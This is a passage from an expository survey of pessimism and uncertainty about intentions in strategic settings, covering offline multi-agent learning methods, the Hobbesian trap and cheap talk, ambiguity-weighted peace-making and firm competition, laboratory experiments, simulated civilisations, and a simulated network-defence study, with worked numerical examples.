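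Nguyen and Wellman call their version COffeE-PSRO, for conservative offline exploration. Like SPaCQL, the earlier method for teams, it measures uncertainty by how much several trained networks disagree, in this case four models of the game. The measure of disagreement, ρ, is the largest difference between any two models' reward predictions, added up over both players. Each new strategy maximises

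average predicted reward − λρ,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the models all predict 4 points from one deal, and predict 6 on average from another with a disagreement of 1, then with λ = 4 the familiar deal is worth 4 and the other only 2. This is own-value pessimism, much like the penalties in single-agent offline learning, except that uncertainty about the other player's reward counts as well.

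Another term addresses coverage of deviations. In a share α of the training rounds, the new strategy plays against an opponent that moves at random. In these rounds the strategy is trained only to keep ρ low, regardless of reward, so it learns to reach positions where the models agree whatever the opponent does next. The random opponent represents all possible deviations, whether or not they would tempt a real player. In the main experiments α starts at 0.2 and falls to zero over the first ten strategies.

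The last component sets the mixture. The usual rule, replicator dynamics (RD), raises the share of a strategy that earns more than the current mixture and lowers the share of one that earns less. Nguyen and Wellman replace it with robust replicator dynamics, or R2D, which borrows worst-case regret from Zhang, Bai and Jiang. R2D uses the highest and lowest of the four models' predictions as the bounds. A strategy's growth rate is the most a player might gain by switching to it from the mixture, minus the most the player might then regret not having picked another strategy.

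Suppose a player mixes evenly between proposing an equal split and holding out for more. The predictions below are invented.

| | Equal split | Holding out |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the four models | 5, 5.5, 5.5, 6 | 3, 4, 5, 8 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5 |
| Highest possible gain over the mixture | 6 − 4 = 2 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Highest possible regret after switching | 8 − 5 = 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Growth rate under R2D | −1 | 1 |

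The 4 is the lowest of the four predictions for the mixture. The average and the lowest prediction both favour the equal split, but R2D moves towards holding out because one model predicts that a player who settles for an equal split would miss out on a payoff of 8. The penalty λρ discourages such strategies during training, but the payoff table omits it. A method called "conservative" can therefore still bargain harder when there is little evidence.

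### The bargaining experiment

Nguyen and Wellman used sets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 recorded negotiations. The players moved at random in half of the sets, and in the other half they used one of five equilibria that PSRO had found with access to the real game. They ran ten trials for each kind of data, with fresh records each time, and every method produced 40 strategies per trial.

The experiments compared COffeE-PSRO with two versions of an earlier method, offline equilibrium finding. The plain version also runs PSRO in a learned model but has no penalties. The copying version mixes the plain version's result with a policy that imitates the recorded play, on the theory that staying close to the data is safer.

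To measure regret, the researchers trained new strategies in the real game to exploit each result. The table shows the two players' summed regret, with the standard deviation across trials. For scale, a typical pool is worth roughly 15 points to a player who gets everything. Every method used R2D to choose its final mixture, and the first column shows the rule each method used while building up its strategies.

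| Method and rule during training | 500, equilibrium play | 500, random play | 1,000, equilibrium play | 1,000, random play | 2,000, equilibrium play | 2,000, random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COffeE-PSRO, R2D | 1.96 ± 0.45 | 3.98 ± 0.60 | 1.22 ± 0.41 | 2.12 ± 0.27 | 0.64 ± 0.12 | 1.40 ± 0.36 |
| COffeE-PSRO, RD | 2.15 ± 0.43 | 3.76 ± 0.75 | 1.34 ± 0.42 | 2.85 ± 0.91 | 1.30 ± 0.59 | 2.42 ± 1.43 |
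| Plain, R2D | 2.47 ± 0.82 | 4.90 ± 1.11 | 1.08 ± 0.37 | 3.25 ± 1.00 | 0.73 ± 0.52 | 1.93 ± 0.49 |
| Plain, RD | 2.11 ± 0.39 | 4.88 ± 1.03 | 1.01 ± 0.19 | 3.68 ± 1.63 | 0.96 ± 0.59 | 2.79 ± 1.98 |
| Copying, R2D | 2.77 ± 0.33 | 3.97 ± 0.65 | 1.89 ± 0.16 | 2.70 ± 0.39 | 1.68 ± 0.22 | 2.79 ± 1.98 |
| Copying, RD | 2.65 ± 0.20 | 3.79 ± 0.46 | 1.98 ± 0.19 | 2.92 ± 0.75 | 1.82 ± 0.18 | 2.65 ± 0.94 |

(Two entries in the last column are identical down to the spread, which may be a copying slip in the paper.)

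COffeE-PSRO with R2D had the lowest average regret on four of the six kinds of data. When RD computed the final mixture instead, COffeE-PSRO had the lowest regret on five of six, with regrets from 0.88 ± 0.35 to 4.23 ± 0.77. Its advantage is clearest on random play with 1,000 or 2,000 records. On equilibrium play, its differences from the plain method are mostly too small to distinguish from noise. At 2,000 records, for example, the plain method trained with R2D had a regret of 0.73, which isn't significantly worse than COffeE-PSRO's 0.64, although the plain method's results varied much more from trial to trial.

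With 500 negotiations of random play, all the methods did badly, and copying did about as well as any of the others. Nguyen and Wellman suggest that the program can't even determine where to be cautious from so little data.

Copying did worst where the records came from equilibrium play, which would be odd in a single-agent task. This happened because a mixture of equilibria need not be an equilibrium. In chicken, for example, the first country attacks and the second gives way in one equilibrium, and the roles are reversed in another. Records drawn equally from the two contain no mutual attacks. But if each country independently imitates its own recorded moves, each attacks half of the time, and a quarter of the rounds end in mutual attack.

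More pessimism helped only up to a point. On 1,000 negotiations of random play with α at 0.2, regret was 2.26 ± 0.47 for λ = 2, 2.12 ± 0.27 for λ = 4 and 3.75 ± 0.81 for λ = 6. Stronger penalties made the learned payoff tables more accurate because they kept the program to strategies that the models predicted well, but some good strategies were not among them. The researchers chose λ and α by measuring regret in the real game on one kind of data, then used the same values for all six kinds. A program with only recorded play couldn't choose them this way, and it's unclear whether the same settings would suit other games.

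### Low regret and failed negotiations

Nguyen and Wellman report regret and the accuracy of the learned models. They don't report how often the players reached a deal, so the experiment can't show whether pessimism led to more or fewer breakdowns.

Regret doesn't measure how often negotiations fail. If both players always demand the whole pool and reject every offer, every negotiation fails, but regret is zero because the only deal available to either player is worth nothing. Regret can also be positive when every negotiation succeeds. For example, it is 2 if the players always agree at once on a division but one of them could have got 2 more points by asking. The measured regret might also be too low, since it counts only the deviations that the researchers' training found.

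To learn about conflict from an experiment like this, one would want to know, besides regret, the rate of agreement, the number of rounds before a deal and the players' total value. All three are easy to record in the simulations that produce the regret figures.

### Solving a game of lower bounds

A simpler approach is to lower everyone's estimated payoffs and solve the resulting game. In the 2021 workshop paper *Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Agents*, Chen computes a lower bound on each agent's value for every joint action and uses these bounds as the payoffs. The algorithm looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, a common signal may coordinate the players, and no player would gain by deciding to ignore the signal before seeing it.

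This assumes that the other players act on cautious estimates of their own payoffs, drawn from the same records. A neighbour with better information or more appetite for risk wouldn't do this. The difference matters most for unfamiliar attacks. Suppose that, in the earlier game of chicken, one-sided attacks are so rare in the records that the lower bounds deduct 4 from both sides' payoffs for those outcomes and nothing from the others.

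| | True payoff in chicken | After deduction | Payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a peaceful neighbour | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Being attacked while peaceful | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| Mutual war | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Mutual peace | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deductions turn chicken into the stag hunt used throughout. Mutual peace and mutual war both look like equilibria, but in the true game each side could gain 3 by breaking the peace, and either side would do better to back down from war. Suspicion of the neighbour restrains a player in chicken, but in the stag hunt it would push the player towards attack. Pessimism about regret would avoid the error about peace, because it would put the possible gain from a surprise attack at 7 instead of −1.

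### Staying close to a reference policy

In 2026 several papers dropped the penalties altogether. They assume instead that each player has a reference policy, such as its past behaviour, and pays a cost for departing from it. The cost is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, let each player maximise

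expected payoff − (1/η) · KL(own policy ‖ reference policy),

where a small η ties the player closely to its reference. Their algorithm estimates the payoffs by fitting the data as well as it can, with nothing subtracted, and computes a Nash equilibrium of this modified game. A player's best response multiplies the reference probability of each action by exp(η × its expected payoff), then rescales the results to add up to 1. An action that the reference policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good its estimate looks, and a rare action needs a large estimated advantage to become common. The reference policy thus does some of the work of a coverage penalty.

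With a hundred times as much data, this bound on regret shrinks to a hundredth of its size, whereas the older bounds for penalties shrink only to a tenth. The learned policy is a best response in the estimated game, so the same estimation error enters the value of following it and the value of deviating, with opposite signs. The errors cancel except for squared terms, which are much smaller when the errors are small. This cancellation fails if the players coordinate through a common signal, and the bound for Chen and Zhang's faster-running algorithm for that case shrinks at the older rate.

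Zhang, Chen and Jiang had proved a similar result for zero-sum games, and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) extends it to games with many steps. Chen and Zhang cover only single-step games, and they prove theorems but report no experiments.

Even without the penalties, Chen and Zhang require data on what happens when one player deviates from its reference policy while the others keep to theirs. A learner can check this condition beforehand because it knows the reference policies, whereas Cui and Du's condition refers to an equilibrium that nobody has found yet. Chen and Zhang's bound also contains the factor exp(ηm), where m is the number of players, which is about 22,000 for ten players with η = 1 and payoffs between 0 and 1.

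For a conflict, the choice of reference policy can matter more than anything in the records. In the stag hunt with exact payoffs and η = 1, if both sides' reference policies attack 4 per cent of the time, the modified game has an equilibrium in which each side attacks 1.6 per cent of the time. If the reference policies attack 96 per cent of the time, it has an equilibrium in which each side attacks 99.8 per cent of the time.

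The theory also assumes that the other players share this attachment to their reference policies, which makes it closer to trust than to intention pessimism. In chicken, with reference policies that attack 4 per cent of the time, each side attacks about 24 per cent of the time in equilibrium. Neither side can gain by changing its policy as long as it is penalised for departing from its reference policy. Without that penalty, either could gain about 1.5 per round by attacking every time.

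## When each side fears the other: the Hobbesian trap and the peace-making game

The first examples of the conflict game treated p, the probability that the neighbour attacks, as a fixed number. But the neighbour's decision also depends on how likely it thinks an attack is. When both sides reason this way, a small chance that someone wants war can lead two players who want peace to attack each other. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes, who argued that because a few people enjoy conquest, everyone else has to be aggressive to survive. Thucydides described the same reasoning. Envoys from Corcyra told Athens that war with Sparta was coming anyway and that Athens should act first, while envoys from Corinth told Sparta much the same about Athens.

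### How fear spreads

Baliga and Sjöström keep the payoffs m and d but make the cost of aggression, c, private. Each player knows its own cost, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be any value between 0 and some maximum.

Suppose the maximum cost in the stag hunt with m = 2 and d = 6 is 10. One player in five has a cost below 2 and is a dominant strategy hawk. If only these players attacked, p would be 0.2 and the break-even cost would be 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8. A player with a cost of 3 would stay peaceful, as in the original example. But players with costs between 2 and 2.8 can do the same calculation, so they attack as well. That raises p to 0.28 and the break-even cost to 3.12, so the player with a cost of 3 now attacks.

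Reassurance spreads from the players with high costs. Four players in ten have costs above 6 and never attack, so p is at most 0.6. The break-even cost is then at most 4.4, so everyone with a higher cost stays peaceful, which lowers the limit on p again, and so on.

| Step | Certain to attack | Certain to stay peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost below 2 | Cost above 6 |
| 2 | Below 2.8 | Above 4.4 |
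| 3 | Below 3.12 | Above 3.76 |
| 4 | Below 3.25 | Above 3.50 |
| Limit | Below 3.33 | Above 3.33 |

The two processes meet at the equilibrium cutoff, x, where a player is indifferent between attacking and not. If C is the maximum cost, a share x/C of players attack, so x = m + (x/C)(d − m). Solving for x gives

x = mC / (C − (d − m)),

which is 20/6, or 3.33, in the example. A third of players attack, although only a fifth would attack a neighbour they knew to be peaceful.

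Each player correctly believes that the other side will attack with probability one third, so none of them is pessimistic in the sense used here. Mutual fear can therefore cause fighting even without pessimism about intentions, which would add to the fighting.

### When everyone attacks

The reassuring process works only if some players would never attack. If the maximum cost is below d, there are no such players, and fear spreads to everybody. Suppose m is only 0.1, d is 6 and the maximum cost is 5. Then 2 per cent of players are dominant strategy hawks, and the other 98 per cent like mutual peace best. Each step of the same reasoning raises the share that attacks, from 2 per cent to 4.4, then 7.1, then 10.4, until it reaches 100 per cent at the fourteenth step. The only equilibrium is for both sides to attack, whatever their costs.

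A small share of committed doves can greatly reduce attacks. Raising the maximum cost from 5 to 7 makes one player in seven a dominant-strategy dove and cuts the share of players who attack in equilibrium from 100 per cent to 9 per cent.

Jervis, who described such spirals in the 1970s, thought that they depended partly on leaders not understanding them. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that leaders who understand the situation perfectly can still be trapped. They also work out when this happens for costs that are not evenly spread. Let F(c) be the probability that a player's cost is at most c. If every possible cost is below d, everyone attacks, however small m is, as long as

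F(c) · d ≥ c for every possible cost c.

The condition fails if low costs are rare enough. Suppose that 2 per cent of players have costs below 0.1, as before, but everyone else's cost is between 4 and 5. At the second step the break-even cost rises to 0.218, but no player has a cost between 0.1 and 0.218, so the spiral stops. Peace among the other 98 per cent is then an equilibrium, though universal attack is one too. An earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd had only a few types of state, and it had no contagion for a similar reason.

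The spiral also requires doubt about both sides. If everyone knew one player's cost, and it was not close to that of a dominant strategy hawk, the other side would have no reason to fear an attack, and peace would again be possible. The result therefore depends on how many leaders are only slightly more peaceful than those who want war, which is very hard to measure.

### Talking before acting

Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on payoffs and commits nobody. It looks useless in this game because every player wants the other to play dove, whatever it plans to do itself, and so would presumably send the most reassuring message available.

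Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talk can still keep the peace, because some players benefit more than others from knowing what the other side will do. A dominant strategy hawk attacks regardless. A player with a high cost mainly wants to avoid being attacked. Players in between care most about matching the other side's action, and in this equilibrium they give up some safety to learn what that action will be. They say "Hawk" and everyone else says "Dove". If both say "Hawk", both keep the peace, because each has shown that it is not a dominant strategy hawk. If the messages differ, both attack. The table applies Baliga and Sjöström's equations to the case in which everyone attacked (m = 0.1, d = 6, maximum cost 5).

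| Type | Cost | Share of players | Message | Action if both send that message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.93 | 18.6% | Dove | Attack |
| Fairly tough | 0.93 to 1.32 | 7.9% | Hawk | Keep the peace |
| Peaceable | Above 1.32 | 73.5% | Dove | Keep the peace |

With these messages, both sides keep the peace about 55 per cent of the time, whereas they never do when they cannot talk. If m is 0.001, the figure rises to about 93 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as m approaches zero.

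Talk stops fear from spreading because players with intermediate costs say "Hawk", which separates them from those who say "Dove". After two "Dove" messages, there is a 20 per cent chance that the other player is very tough, so anyone with a cost below 1.29 would want to attack. But the players with costs between 0.93 and 1.32 have all said "Hawk", so none of them remain to join the very tough players in attacking. Peaceable players are still sometimes attacked by very tough ones who said "Dove". Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as an example of such an insincere message.

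The theorem shows that this equilibrium exists, but not that two governments would find it. There is also an equilibrium in which both sides expect messages to be ignored, so they ignore them and everyone attacks. Talk also doesn't help if m is large, because the other side is then too likely to be a dominant strategy hawk. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) describes another limit. In its model, a conflict between ordinary players continues until one of them mistakes an aggressive act for a peaceful one. If the probability of that mistake is 5 per cent per period, the conflict lasts 20 periods on average, with or without messages.

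A third party can also use talk to start a conflict. Suppose that an extremist in country A wants A to attack, and knows A's cost of attacking. In the stag hunt with a maximum cost of 10, a public provocation leads country B to attack if B's cost is below 6, and A to attack if A's cost is below 4.4. The extremist provokes B only when A's cost is between 3.41 and 4.4, because in that range the provocation changes A's decision. The extremist's presence makes attacks more likely even when there is no provocation, because B then has reason to suspect that A would attack anyway. The cutoffs in that case are 3.41 for A and 3.51 for B, compared with 3.33 for both without the extremist. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped to set off the Second Intifada.

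In chicken, by contrast, a provocateur has no influence but a pacifist does. Baliga and Sjöström show that a peace rally in country A can make B more aggressive, and A then backs down out of fear. The rally benefits B, and A's leader would ban it if possible.

### Doubt as a deterrent

Fear restrains some players in chicken. With m = 6, d = 2 and a maximum cost of 10, the formula for the cutoff gives 60/14, or 4.29. Players with costs between 4.29 and 6, who make up 17 per cent of the total, would attack a neighbour that was sure to give way, but they hold back because the neighbour might attack. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by fear". It also encourages tougher players to attack, because they know that some opponents will back down.

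A reputation for hostility therefore has different effects in the two games. In chicken, if everyone knows that one side tends to be more hostile, that side becomes more aggressive and the other more cautious. In the stag hunt, the side with the milder reputation feels more threatened, and it may be the one that attacks if the two sides turn out to have the same cost.

Uncertainty can prevent war when the players don't know which game they are playing. In *The Hobbesian Trap*'s model of arms inspections, a major power is considering an attack on a small country that may have weapons of mass destruction. A greedy power wants the country's resources and attacks if the country is probably unarmed, while a fearful power wants to remove a threat and attacks if the country is probably armed.

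Suppose, using invented numbers, that the greedy power attacks if the probability of weapons is below 30 per cent, and the fearful power attacks if it is above 60 per cent. Neither attacks a country that has a 40 per cent chance of being armed and never reveals whether it is. If inspectors published the truth, the fearful power would attack the country if it were armed, and the greedy power would attack if it were not. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Saddam Hussein, who had such weapons in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and did not reveal the truth in either period.

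Secrecy works in the model only if the small country can't tell whether the power it faces is greedy or fearful. If it knew that the power was fearful, it would invite inspectors whenever it had no weapons, so a refusal would prove that it had them. Secrecy also fails if the power is too pessimistic. A power that treats a 40 per cent chance of weapons as 70 per cent still holds back if it is greedy, but attacks if it is fearful.

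### A weight on the worst outcome

The players in these models trust their estimates of what the other side will do. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2007), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, study players who don't. Economists speak of ambiguity when the probabilities of the possible outcomes are unknown, and Eichberger and colleagues apply the idea to an opponent's behaviour. A player values each of its actions at

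λ × best outcome + γ × worst outcome + (1 − λ − γ) × expected outcome,

where the best and worst are taken over everything that the opponent could do. The weight λ measures optimism and γ measures pessimism (it has nothing to do with the discount factor). With both at zero, the player maximises expected value. With γ = 1, it follows maximin.

This measures intention pessimism directly. In the conflict game with λ = 0, it has the same effect as raising p to p + γ(1 − p). In the first stag hunt, where c was 3 and p was 0.2, a player attacks once γ is above about 0.06. In the first game of chicken, the player backs down only once γ is above about 0.69.

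In equilibrium, each side correctly expects the other to choose a best response but does not fully rely on that expectation. Suppose a company would earn 1 by entering a market if the established firm accepted it, and would lose 3 in a price war. The company correctly expects the established firm to accept it, because that firm would also lose from a price war. But if γ is above 0.25, the company still stays out.

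A firm that stays out never learns how the established firm would have reacted. Eichberger and colleagues treat γ as fixed but suspect it would fall as a player saw its opponent behave as expected.

### The peace-making game

Eichberger and colleagues apply these weights to a game between two parties to a conflict. Each party chooses how much effort to put into making peace, from 0 to 1. If both make full effort, the conflict ends and each receives a benefit of 1. Otherwise each receives ε × (sum of the two efforts)², where ε is small because partial effort brings only a partial lull. Effort also reduces the payoff of the party making it.

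Let ε be 0.1 and let full effort subtract 0.5 from the payoff. The best choice is always either no effort or full effort, because the benefit rises more and more steeply with effort. For example, half effort against a fully committed partner gives a payoff of 0.1 × 1.5² − 0.25 = −0.025, which is worse than making no effort.

| Own effort | Other side makes full effort | Other side makes no effort |
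|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| None | 0.1 | 0 |

This is a stag hunt. Without pessimism, both parties making full effort is an equilibrium, and so is neither making any.

Now suppose that a party expects full effort from the other side but gives weight γ to the possibility that none will come, with no optimism. Full effort is worth 0.5(1 − γ) − 0.4γ, or 0.5 − 0.9γ. No effort is worth 0.1(1 − γ). The advantage of full effort is therefore

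0.4 − 0.8γ,

which is positive only if γ is below 0.5. At γ = 0.4, full effort is worth 0.14 and no effort 0.06. At γ = 0.6, they are worth −0.04 and 0.04. Once the weight passes 0.5, neither side makes an effort, even though each would gain 0.5 from peace and neither has any wish to exploit the other.

The smaller the deduction from a side's payoff for making full effort, the more pessimistic the sides can be and still make peace. If the deduction is 0.3, the limit on γ rises to 0.75, and if it is 0.7, the limit falls to 0.25. Below a deduction of 0.1, both sides make full effort however pessimistic they are, and above 0.9, neither makes any.

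Optimism has the opposite effect. If λ is above 0.5, a party makes full effort even when it expects none from the other side, so the only equilibrium is the peaceful one. Eichberger and colleagues quote Garret FitzGerald, a former Irish prime minister, who thought the peace process in Northern Ireland could not have succeeded without ambiguity about almost everything, including the meaning of the ceasefire. On their account, that ambiguity would have helped only because enough of those involved responded to it with hope, but the game does not explain where such hope comes from.

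### Judging a partner by the worst type

Complete pessimism makes a partner's clear record useless, as in the earlier example from *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*. In that model, each player meets an older partner when young and a younger one when old. Anyone who defects against a cooperator gets a bad record, which the next partner sees. Honest players cooperate with partners who have a clear record. Strategic players pursue their own payoffs and always defect when old, because they will have no later partner.

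Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets b, which is more than 1, and the cooperator loses an amount between 0 and 1 that differs from player to player. Suppose that b is 1.5 and 60 per cent of players are honest. If players maximise expected payoffs, then in the only equilibrium every strategic young player cooperates with a partner who has a clear record. The table shows the total payoff over both meetings for a young player who would lose 0.5 by cooperating with a defector.

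| Action when young | Honest partner | Strategic partner | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Defect | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Cooperating keeps the record clear, so the player can earn 1.5 when old by defecting against a young cooperator. Defecting against an honest partner earns 1.5 immediately and nothing later. Defecting against a strategic partner, who also defects, earns nothing immediately but leaves the record clear.

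A player that judges each action by the worst type of partner compares 1.0 with 1.5 and defects. Every other strategic young player with a loss above zero also defects, whatever the share of honest players.

A player who is only partly pessimistic can still cooperate. If the player in the table uses the weights from the peace-making game, with no optimism, and everyone else behaves as before, it cooperates as long as γ is below 0.44. A player who would lose 1 by being exploited cooperates only if γ is below 0.17.

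### Rival firms

Competition between firms can involve either strategic substitutes or strategic complements. In one of Eichberger and colleagues' models, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. The more one firm expects the other to produce, the less it wants to produce, as in chicken. In the other model, the firms sell similar products and choose prices. If one firm expects the other to set a low price, it lowers its own price too, as in the stag hunt.

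Pessimism has opposite effects in the two markets. The table uses the case without optimism. In the first market, the price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 0.1 to make. In the second, the number of units a firm sells is 2 plus the other firm's price minus twice its own price, and each unit costs 0.5 to make.

| | No pessimism | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms choose quantities: output of each | 0.30 | 0.27 |
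| Resulting price | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Profit of each | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| Firms choose prices: price of each | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Profit of each | 0.50 | 0.46 |

When firms choose quantities, each fears that the other will flood the market, so both produce less and earn more. When they choose prices, each fears being undercut, so both charge less and earn less.

In the quantity game, an observer could not tell this fear from pessimism about the firm's own costs. A firm with weight γ on the worst case produces as much as an expected-value maximiser whose unit cost is c/(1 − γ), where c is now the true unit cost, so at γ = 0.5 it produces as if its unit cost had doubled.

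The prediction for quantities has exceptions. If production is free and neither firm is optimistic, pessimism has no effect, because a firm loses nothing by producing for a market where the price is zero. If firms are optimistic as well as pessimistic, and λ is more than three times the unit cost, greater pessimism raises output.

A more general difficulty arises when the two sides are not equally pessimistic. Under strategic complements, each side responds to the other by moving in the same direction, and Eichberger and colleagues prove that pessimism shifts the highest and lowest equilibria in a predictable direction. *Optimism and pessimism in games* (Kelsey and Eichberger, 2014) also studies how such attitudes change behaviour under strategic complements. Under strategic substitutes, each side's pessimism makes it hold back, but its rival's restraint encourages it to do more. In the quantity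 game, if one firm has γ = 0.1 and the other has γ = 0.5, the first produces 0.33, more than the 0.30 it would produce if neither were pessimistic. In a conflict that resembles chicken, a mildly suspicious government could likewise become more aggressive because its neighbour is much more suspicious.

### Testing the opposite effects in the laboratory

*Strategic ambiguity and decision-making* (Kelsey and Le Roux, 2017) tested whether people behave as these models predict. The 181 participants, from St Stephen's College in New Delhi and the University of Exeter, played two games with strategic complements and two with strategic substitutes. Each player had three options, one of which gave the same payoff whatever the opponent did. The theory predicts that pessimistic players will choose this safe option in all four games, moving away from the ordinary Nash equilibrium in a direction that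 depends on the type of game.

Players usually took the safe option. Among those who chose the rows of the payoff table, an average of 69 per cent took it in the games with complements, and 54 and 65 per cent did so in the two games with substitutes. Those who chose the columns took it 74 and 63 per cent of the time in the games with substitutes. They took it 83 and 93 per cent of the time in the games with complements, but this is weaker evidence of pessimism because the safe option was also their Nash equilibrium choice. In an earlier experiment, reported in *An experimental study on the effect of ambiguity in a coordination game*, Kelsey and Roux (2015) also found that players often chose a safe option that was not part of any Nash equilibrium.

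Kelsey and Le Roux conclude that ambiguity has opposite effects in the two kinds of game, but their evidence is indirect. They did not make some opponents harder to predict than others, and people who dislike risk would also choose a guaranteed payoff. They reply that the stakes, £2 for every 100 points, were too small for ordinary risk aversion to matter much. Fairness may also have influenced some choices, since about 40 per cent of row players in one of the games with substitutes chose an equilibrium with equal payoffs. In both games with substitutes, the Nash equilibrium was better for both players than the safe outcome, so the experiment could not show pessimism making both sides better off, as it does when firms choose quantities.

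The participants also bet on draws from an urn, which allowed Kelsey and Le Roux to compare uncertainty about people with uncertainty about chance. The urn held 90 balls, 30 marked X and the rest marked Y or Z in unknown proportions. When a correct bet on any letter earned 100 points, 73 per cent of participants chose X, the only letter whose probability they knew. When a correct bet on X earned 95 points instead, 74 per cent chose Y or Z. Most participants would not give up even 5 points to avoid the unknown proportions, although most had played safe against another person.

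Participants who chose the safe option in one game tended to choose it in the others, but they were no more cautious in their bets. The link between choosing the safe option and betting on X was weak and, if anything, negative, and only 5 per cent of participants always chose both. Participants were no more suspicious of foreign opponents. When Exeter students played against both local and Indian opponents, the row players chose the safe option less often against the Indian opponents in three of the four games.

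## Simulated agents that must guess each other's intentions

People bring their own suspicions to a laboratory game, but in a simulation researchers can set what each side believes about the other and see which beliefs lead to an attack. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) does this with two imaginary civilisations in space.

### Civilisations that cannot talk

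Each civilisation has a technology level between 0 and 1, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The level determines how far the civilisation can see and attack. At 0.5 it can reach a tenth of the way across the model's square universe, and above about 0.96 it can reach everything. At each step, one randomly chosen civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys a target that is within reach and less advanced than the attacker, and otherwise fails. Hiding makes a civilisation look less advanced than it is. The two sides cannot communicate.

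A civilisation loses 1 if the other destroys it. Kuusela and Roy call a civilisation "selfish" if it loses nothing by attacking and "weakly universalist" if it loses 0.1, which mostly represents moral reluctance. Neither kind gains anything directly from an attack, so m in the conflict game would be zero. The only good reason to accept a loss of 0.1 for an attack is to avoid destruction later.

The civilisations also differ in how they reason about each other. A civilisation at level 0 acts at random. One at level 1 assumes its rival is at level 0 and plans accordingly, and one at level 2 assumes its rival is at level 1. The researchers stopped at level 2, so mutual fear can't keep escalating as it does in the Hobbesian trap.

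When attacking carried no penalty, about a quarter of all actions were attacks. These attacks are poor evidence of fear, because one civilisation usually dominated the other so completely that it had nothing to gain or lose by attacking again. The dominant civilisation still attacked on about half of its turns. Attacks became rare once they carried a penalty.

### A rival that may overtake

Kuusela and Roy study fear by setting up a case in which the weaker civilisation may soon overtake the stronger one. The table shows what the stronger side does.

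| What the stronger side assumes about its rival | Attacking is free | Attacking costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| It acts at random | Always attacks | Attacks more often the surer it is of being overtaken |
| It reasons, and attacking costs it the same | Always attacks | Never attacks |
| It reasons, and has a 50% chance of being selfish | Not tested | Attacks in up to about 23% of runs |

A random rival is dangerous because it will eventually attack for no reason. It doesn't dislike attacking, and it doesn't consider whether the other side is a threat. If it became stronger, it could destroy the other side on any turn. The side that is currently stronger therefore strikes first, even though it has no theory about its rival's intentions. A rational rival that dislikes attacking would gain nothing from an attack after overtaking the stronger side, which could no longer threaten it. The stronger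 side knows this and leaves it alone.

The study's title is therefore a little misleading. Reasoning about the rival's reasoning removed the strikes when attacking carried a penalty and each side knew the other's penalty. The strikes returned when the stronger side was unsure of its rival's penalty, because a selfish rival might attack after overtaking it.

The stronger side struck more often when it thought it was more likely to be overtaken. It never struck when it put the chance below 50 per cent. It struck in 3 to 6 per cent of runs when it put the chance between 50 and 75 per cent, and in 14 to 23 per cent when it put the chance above 75 per cent. The confidence intervals extend nearly 25 percentage points either way, so the true rate behind the 23 per cent figure could be anywhere from almost zero to almost one in two. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because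 all four settings with the highest chance of being overtaken produced strikes and none of the eight with the lowest did.

This is ordinary uncertainty about intentions, not intention pessimism. The stronger side gives 50 per cent weight to the possibility that its rival is selfish, so it counts only half the danger from a selfish rival. If we ignore the discount on later losses, a strike is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of destruction by more than 10 percentage points. A worst-case planner would count the full danger from a selfish rival, and so would strike at a lower chance of being overtaken. Kuusela and Roy did not simulate such a planner.

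They call these strikes pre-emptive, but in the terms used earlier they are preventive, because the stronger side fears a shift in power rather than an imminent attack. The weaker side can't strike successfully, and the same uncertainty leads it to hide. It hid in 31 to 50 per cent of runs when it didn't know how costly attacking was for its rival, and in at most 8 per cent when it knew that attacking was costly for both.

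The model also rules out most reasons to doubt that an attack would work. Kuusela and Roy cite Korhonen's argument that such doubts would deter attacks across space. The target might have become stronger than the attacker by the time the attack arrived, survivors might take revenge, and other civilisations might turn on the attacker. In the model, attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target. If Korhonen's doubts were added, own-value pessimism would lower the estimated value of attacking, which might prevent some of the strikes.

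### Preparing for an attacker that knows everything

A defender can also be too pessimistic about what its opponent knows. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) measured how much this mistake hurts the defender on a simulated network of 50 computers. The attacker spreads ransomware from one machine and wins if it controls more than 80 per cent of the network. The defender wins by removing the attacker or holding on until time runs out. Some of the defender's alarms are false.

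The researchers trained two defenders with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. One practised against an attacker that could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbours, and the other against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw. After 3,000 training games, each defender played 500 test games against each kind of attacker.

The defender that had prepared for the all-seeing attacker did worse on average. Galinkin and colleagues show the rewards only in a plot, but they list how often each defender took each action.

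| Action, from cheapest to most expensive | Trained against the all-seeing attacker | Trained against the limited attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 1.4% |
| Scan for intruders | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Make a machine slightly less vulnerable | 16.1% | 20.7% |
| Make a machine safe | 38.8% | 41.3% |
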